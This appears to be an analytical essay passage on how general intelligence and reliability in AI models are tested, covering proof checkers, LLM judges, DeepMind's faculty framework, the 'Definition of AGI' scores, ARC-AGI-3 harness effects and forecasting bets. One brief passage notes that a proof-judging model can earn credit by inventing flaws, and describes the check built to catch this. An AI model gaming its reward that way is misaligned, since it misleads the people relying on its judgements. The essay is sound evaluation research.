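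It is fair to credit whoever chose the method. A model that chooses to write a program for an unfamiliar task, then tests and corrects it, has shown good judgement about its own limits, which is part of higher-order reasoning. If engineers had to design the procedure for that task, much of the intelligence was theirs. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the whole system on new kinds of task without changing the software around the model. MAKER hasn't passed such a test, whereas current agents that choose their own tools at least attempt one every day.

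A checker contributes less than its effect on reliability suggests. The proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can't propose a good one, so it wouldn't help a model that never produced the right ideas. The more open-ended the task, the more success depends on whatever generates the candidate solutions.

### Tasks without a dependable checker

No program can check whether a medical diagnosis, a business plan or a forecast is right at the time it is made. Developers often use a second language model as a judge, but it tends to make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers to questions with known answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underestimated the accuracy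 of stronger models because they mistook right answers for wrong ones.

Training can improve a judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system for writing mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where there is often no final answer to check, or a correct one says little about whether the proof is valid. One model, the judge, learns to find flaws in proofs. A further check tests whether those flaws are real, because a judge can earn credit for strictness by inventing them. The model that writes the proofs then learns to find and fix its own flaws before submitting. The system did well on competition problems, where experts agree on what makes a proof valid. They agree much less on what makes a business plan good, so a judge of plans would have no comparable standard to learn from.

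The study of Colombian law suggests how much a dependable checker could improve on majority voting. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, 14 points more than the majority vote got right. When the vote was wrong, at least one model had usually given the right answer. A lawyer could identify that answer by looking up the statute, at least for questions that a statute settles.

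## Tests of general intelligence that demand reasoning and explanation

Most tests of reasoning examine one weakness at a time, but a few proposals are meant to cover general intelligence as a whole. To require reliable and explainable reasoning, such a test would have to repeat each task, vary its details, include long tasks, and check the reasons behind the answers. None of the five proposals below meets all four requirements.

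### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, but this definition doesn't specify them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a list of ten for Google DeepMind. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

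Reasoning includes deduction, induction, analogy, mathematics, and inference to the best explanation. Burnell and colleagues add that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count. But their framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a tester can't apply this exclusion directly. At best, a tester can set problems so unfamiliar that no learned pattern fits them.

Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. It includes judging how likely an answer is to be right and noticing and correcting errors, so it is the faculty closest to the self-monitoring part of higher-order reasoning. Persuasion and deception have their own entries, but self-explanation does not. The nearest entry is knowledge of one's own behavioural tendencies, which a system could have without knowing how it reached a particular answer.

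The evaluation has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and should vary in format and difficulty. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
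3. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of people that the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

Most people wouldn't score above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is higher.

Burnell and colleagues warn that repeating a task can give "wildly different results", especially if it has many steps. They treat this variation as noise that testers should quantify before comparing systems. For someone relying on the system, the variation is itself a fault, but the profile doesn't show it, because a system has the same place in the human distribution whether it fails the same tasks each time or different ones.

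The paper's sample profiles are of hypothetical systems, because good tests were lacking for much of the list. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Lothian, who entered a test of executive functions, explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) that existing benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has really solved a new problem.

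### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their co-authors include Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They rely on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. The definition gives ten abilities 10 points each:

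| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

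In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind. It got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which tests whether a model can work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

Avoiding hallucination, or invented facts, is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieving memories. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that he never fought there. Both models scored 0 out of 4. But a system that failed only this part would still score 96 out of 100, and no points depend on whether a system can explain its answers.

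*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing the list of abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favourable subset, but notes that the definition doesn't require abilities to transfer to new conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions in case a developer has trained on them, but they don't say how many versions a system must get right. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that systems are "tested once and scored", and that equal weights let a system make up for having no memory by being fast.

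Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the scores. If s₁ to sₙ are a system's scores on n abilities, their generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0, it is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

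The stricter measure rightly penalises a missing ability, but the 24% is partly arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, whereas replacing its zero for memory storage with 1% would give about 39%. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by recommending looking at the whole profile. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia.

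Human intelligence tests also rely on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, a pattern that may not hold for models. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), psychologists already used this statistical pattern to define general intelligence, but AI researchers have largely debated the concept without using that definition. The pattern is why a short test can reveal so much about a person. The same inference can fail badly for a model. GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics but 0 for storing memories, so a model would need a much longer test.

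In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is more than a year out of date. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* discussed that score alongside things models still couldn't do, such as finishing a Pokémon game. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles, tests whether a system can learn something new. The organisation ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* describes hundreds of original turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player must try actions, work out what they do, discover what counts as winning, and use that knowledge on harder levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities tested as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning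 and execution.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so the score depends on how many actions a system takes. In its basic form, the score for a completed level is

(actions a good first-time human player took / actions the system took)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An overall score of 63% could therefore come from a system that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human player. It could also come from one that matched the human player on 63% of levels and failed the rest. The second system would be much less reliable.

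The launch announcement gave people a score of 100% and the best AI 0.26%. Lemmy forum user brianpeiris quotes ARC Prize's explanation that ten people tried each game and that a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. Six or more people completed many of the games. The 100% therefore means that every game is humanly possible, though a randomly chosen person would fail some of them.

AI scores rose very quickly, though they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

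| System (2026) | Setup | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's own test | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Model baseline | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's agent system, AVO | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs' contest winner | Offline | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 result is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude results are from NVIDIA (2026). EconoTimes (2026) reports both results for GPT-6 Astra. The last two rows are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The systems didn't all play the same games, so small differences mean little.

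OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other enabled compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. A person who forgot the reason for every move would also do badly, so the score without these settings was a poor measure of how well the model could reason.

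ARC Prize has good reason to use a standard harness, since engineers can raise a score by building their own knowledge of the games into a custom one. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, because that is what people use. Letting a model keep its own notes seems fair under either approach, because it adds memory but no knowledge of the game.

Some of the best systems write down the rules they infer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one called Retrodict, which records every frame of a game and acts on a proposed rule only if the rule accounts for everything recorded so far. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. They scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card and an open model that had not been trained on the test games.

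These written rules explain the game, and people can check them by testing whether they predict what happens next. They may not accurately describe why the agent chose a move. ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for the rules, though ARC Prize read 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to see where the models went wrong.

### A forecast and a bet

The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will announce the first general AI system. The system must meet four criteria:

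- **Conversation:** it must "reliably" pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The University of Sydney and others report benchmark scores, but these don't show whether a model would survive two hours with a hostile judge.
- **Knowledge:** it must average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject. This is probably no longer an obstacle, since chatbots score above 90% on popular tests, as the University of Sydney (2026) notes.
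- **Programming:** it must solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems on the first attempt. Models that can complete day-long software tasks should find most of these easy.
- **Robotics:** it must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Progress in mathematics and software says little about this.

Metaculus's question requires one system to do all of this and to be able to "explain its reasoning" on the exam questions. Few other definitions of AGI mention explanation. According to the question's text, the requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs joined together, not to be a separate test of introspection. A fluent but unfaithful explanation would therefore probably be enough.

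Marcus prefers specific challenges. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things that AI wouldn't be able to do by 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk didn't accept. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

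| Task | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Convert arbitrary written proofs into a form that software can check | Close. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem follows a published account, but "arbitrary" covers much more. |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Close, judging by ARC-AGI-3, though commercial games are more varied. |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable. Models have solved famous problems in mathematics, but a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. |
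| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Hard to judge, because ordinary tests can't prove that no bugs remain. |
| Write biographies without invented facts, and legal briefs without invented cases (two tasks) | Depends on how many examples the judges read, since one invention spoils a document. |
| Understand a new film, and a new novel (two tasks) | Depends on the judges' questions and on how many mistakes they allow. |
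| Write a Pulitzer-level book, and an Oscar-level screenplay (two tasks) | Mostly a matter of taste. |

The bet depends more on reliability than its ambitious items suggest. If AI failed at the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks, Brundage would need it to succeed at all the others. Even with an independent 95% chance on each, he would win only 66% of the time, and he needs a 91% chance to break even at these stakes. Several task descriptions use the word "reliably" or forbid any invention, but the terms don't specify how many attempts the judges should make.

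### What the tests leave out

| Test | Repetition | Variation | Length | Justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's framework | Treats differences between runs as noise | Private tasks in several formats | Includes multi-step tasks | Tests confidence and error detection, but not explanation |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Sets no number of attempts | Recommends rewording | Mostly short tasks, with some films and documents | Gives no points for reasons |
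| ARC-AGI-3 | Tests first encounters | New games and levels | Many actions over several levels | Doesn't score reasons |
| Metaculus question | Says "reliably", without a number | Leaves it to the Turing-test judges | A two-hour conversation and a model kit | Requires an explanation, but not a faithful one |
| Marcus and Brundage's bet | Says "reliably", without a number | New films, novels and games | Whole books and large programs | Checks the steps of formal proofs |

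Repeated testing is the easiest gap to fill, because a tester can erase a model's history and run it on the same game again. *Humanity's First Exam* already requires 16 correct answers across four versions of a question. Setting a human standard is harder, because a person can play a game for the first time only once and would therefore need many different games of equal difficulty.

Tests also become less informative when models score near the maximum. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a best contest score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025, and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. Fourati noted that GPT-5's score of 24% on the stricter AGI measure was close to its ARC-AGI-2 score of about 18%, and took this as a sign that the measure was sound. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores since then makes the match look more like a coincidence, because nothing suggests that models'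 weakest abilities have improved nearly as much.

Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that models failed, and this kind of selection can make later scores rise even if models haven't improved. Suppose a model gets each question in a large collection right half the time. If a test includes only the questions that the model got wrong on one attempt, the model will score about 50% on the next attempt without having improved. Part of the rise in scores on such a test may therefore not reflect progress.

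A model's familiarity with a type of problem can also change what a question measures. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason about the next problem, while the second may only have to continue a pattern. Because both models can give the same answer, the researchers want testers to grade whether the reasoning steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model did. Faithfulness would be harder to grade.

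### What a pass would establish

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence that a system can learn unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as a capable person. The score is difficult to dismiss as memorisation when the games are private. A perfect score on *A Definition of AGI* would show a breadth of ability that GPT-5 clearly lacked. But Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI will automate, and Burnell and colleagues say a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system in the setting where people will use it.

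A perfect score is also limited evidence of reliability. By the pⁿ formula, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. If a system passes all 300, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure. Both conclusions apply only to tasks like the ones in the test.

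ARC-AGI-3 could be extended to also test explanations. After a few levels, the system would write down the rules it had inferred, and testers would use them to predict what happens on levels it hadn't seen. Correct predictions over many games and repeated attempts would show that the system could form and state a sound theory. To find out whether it chose its moves because of that theory, testers would also have to check that its stated reasons helped them predict its next moves, including its mistakes.
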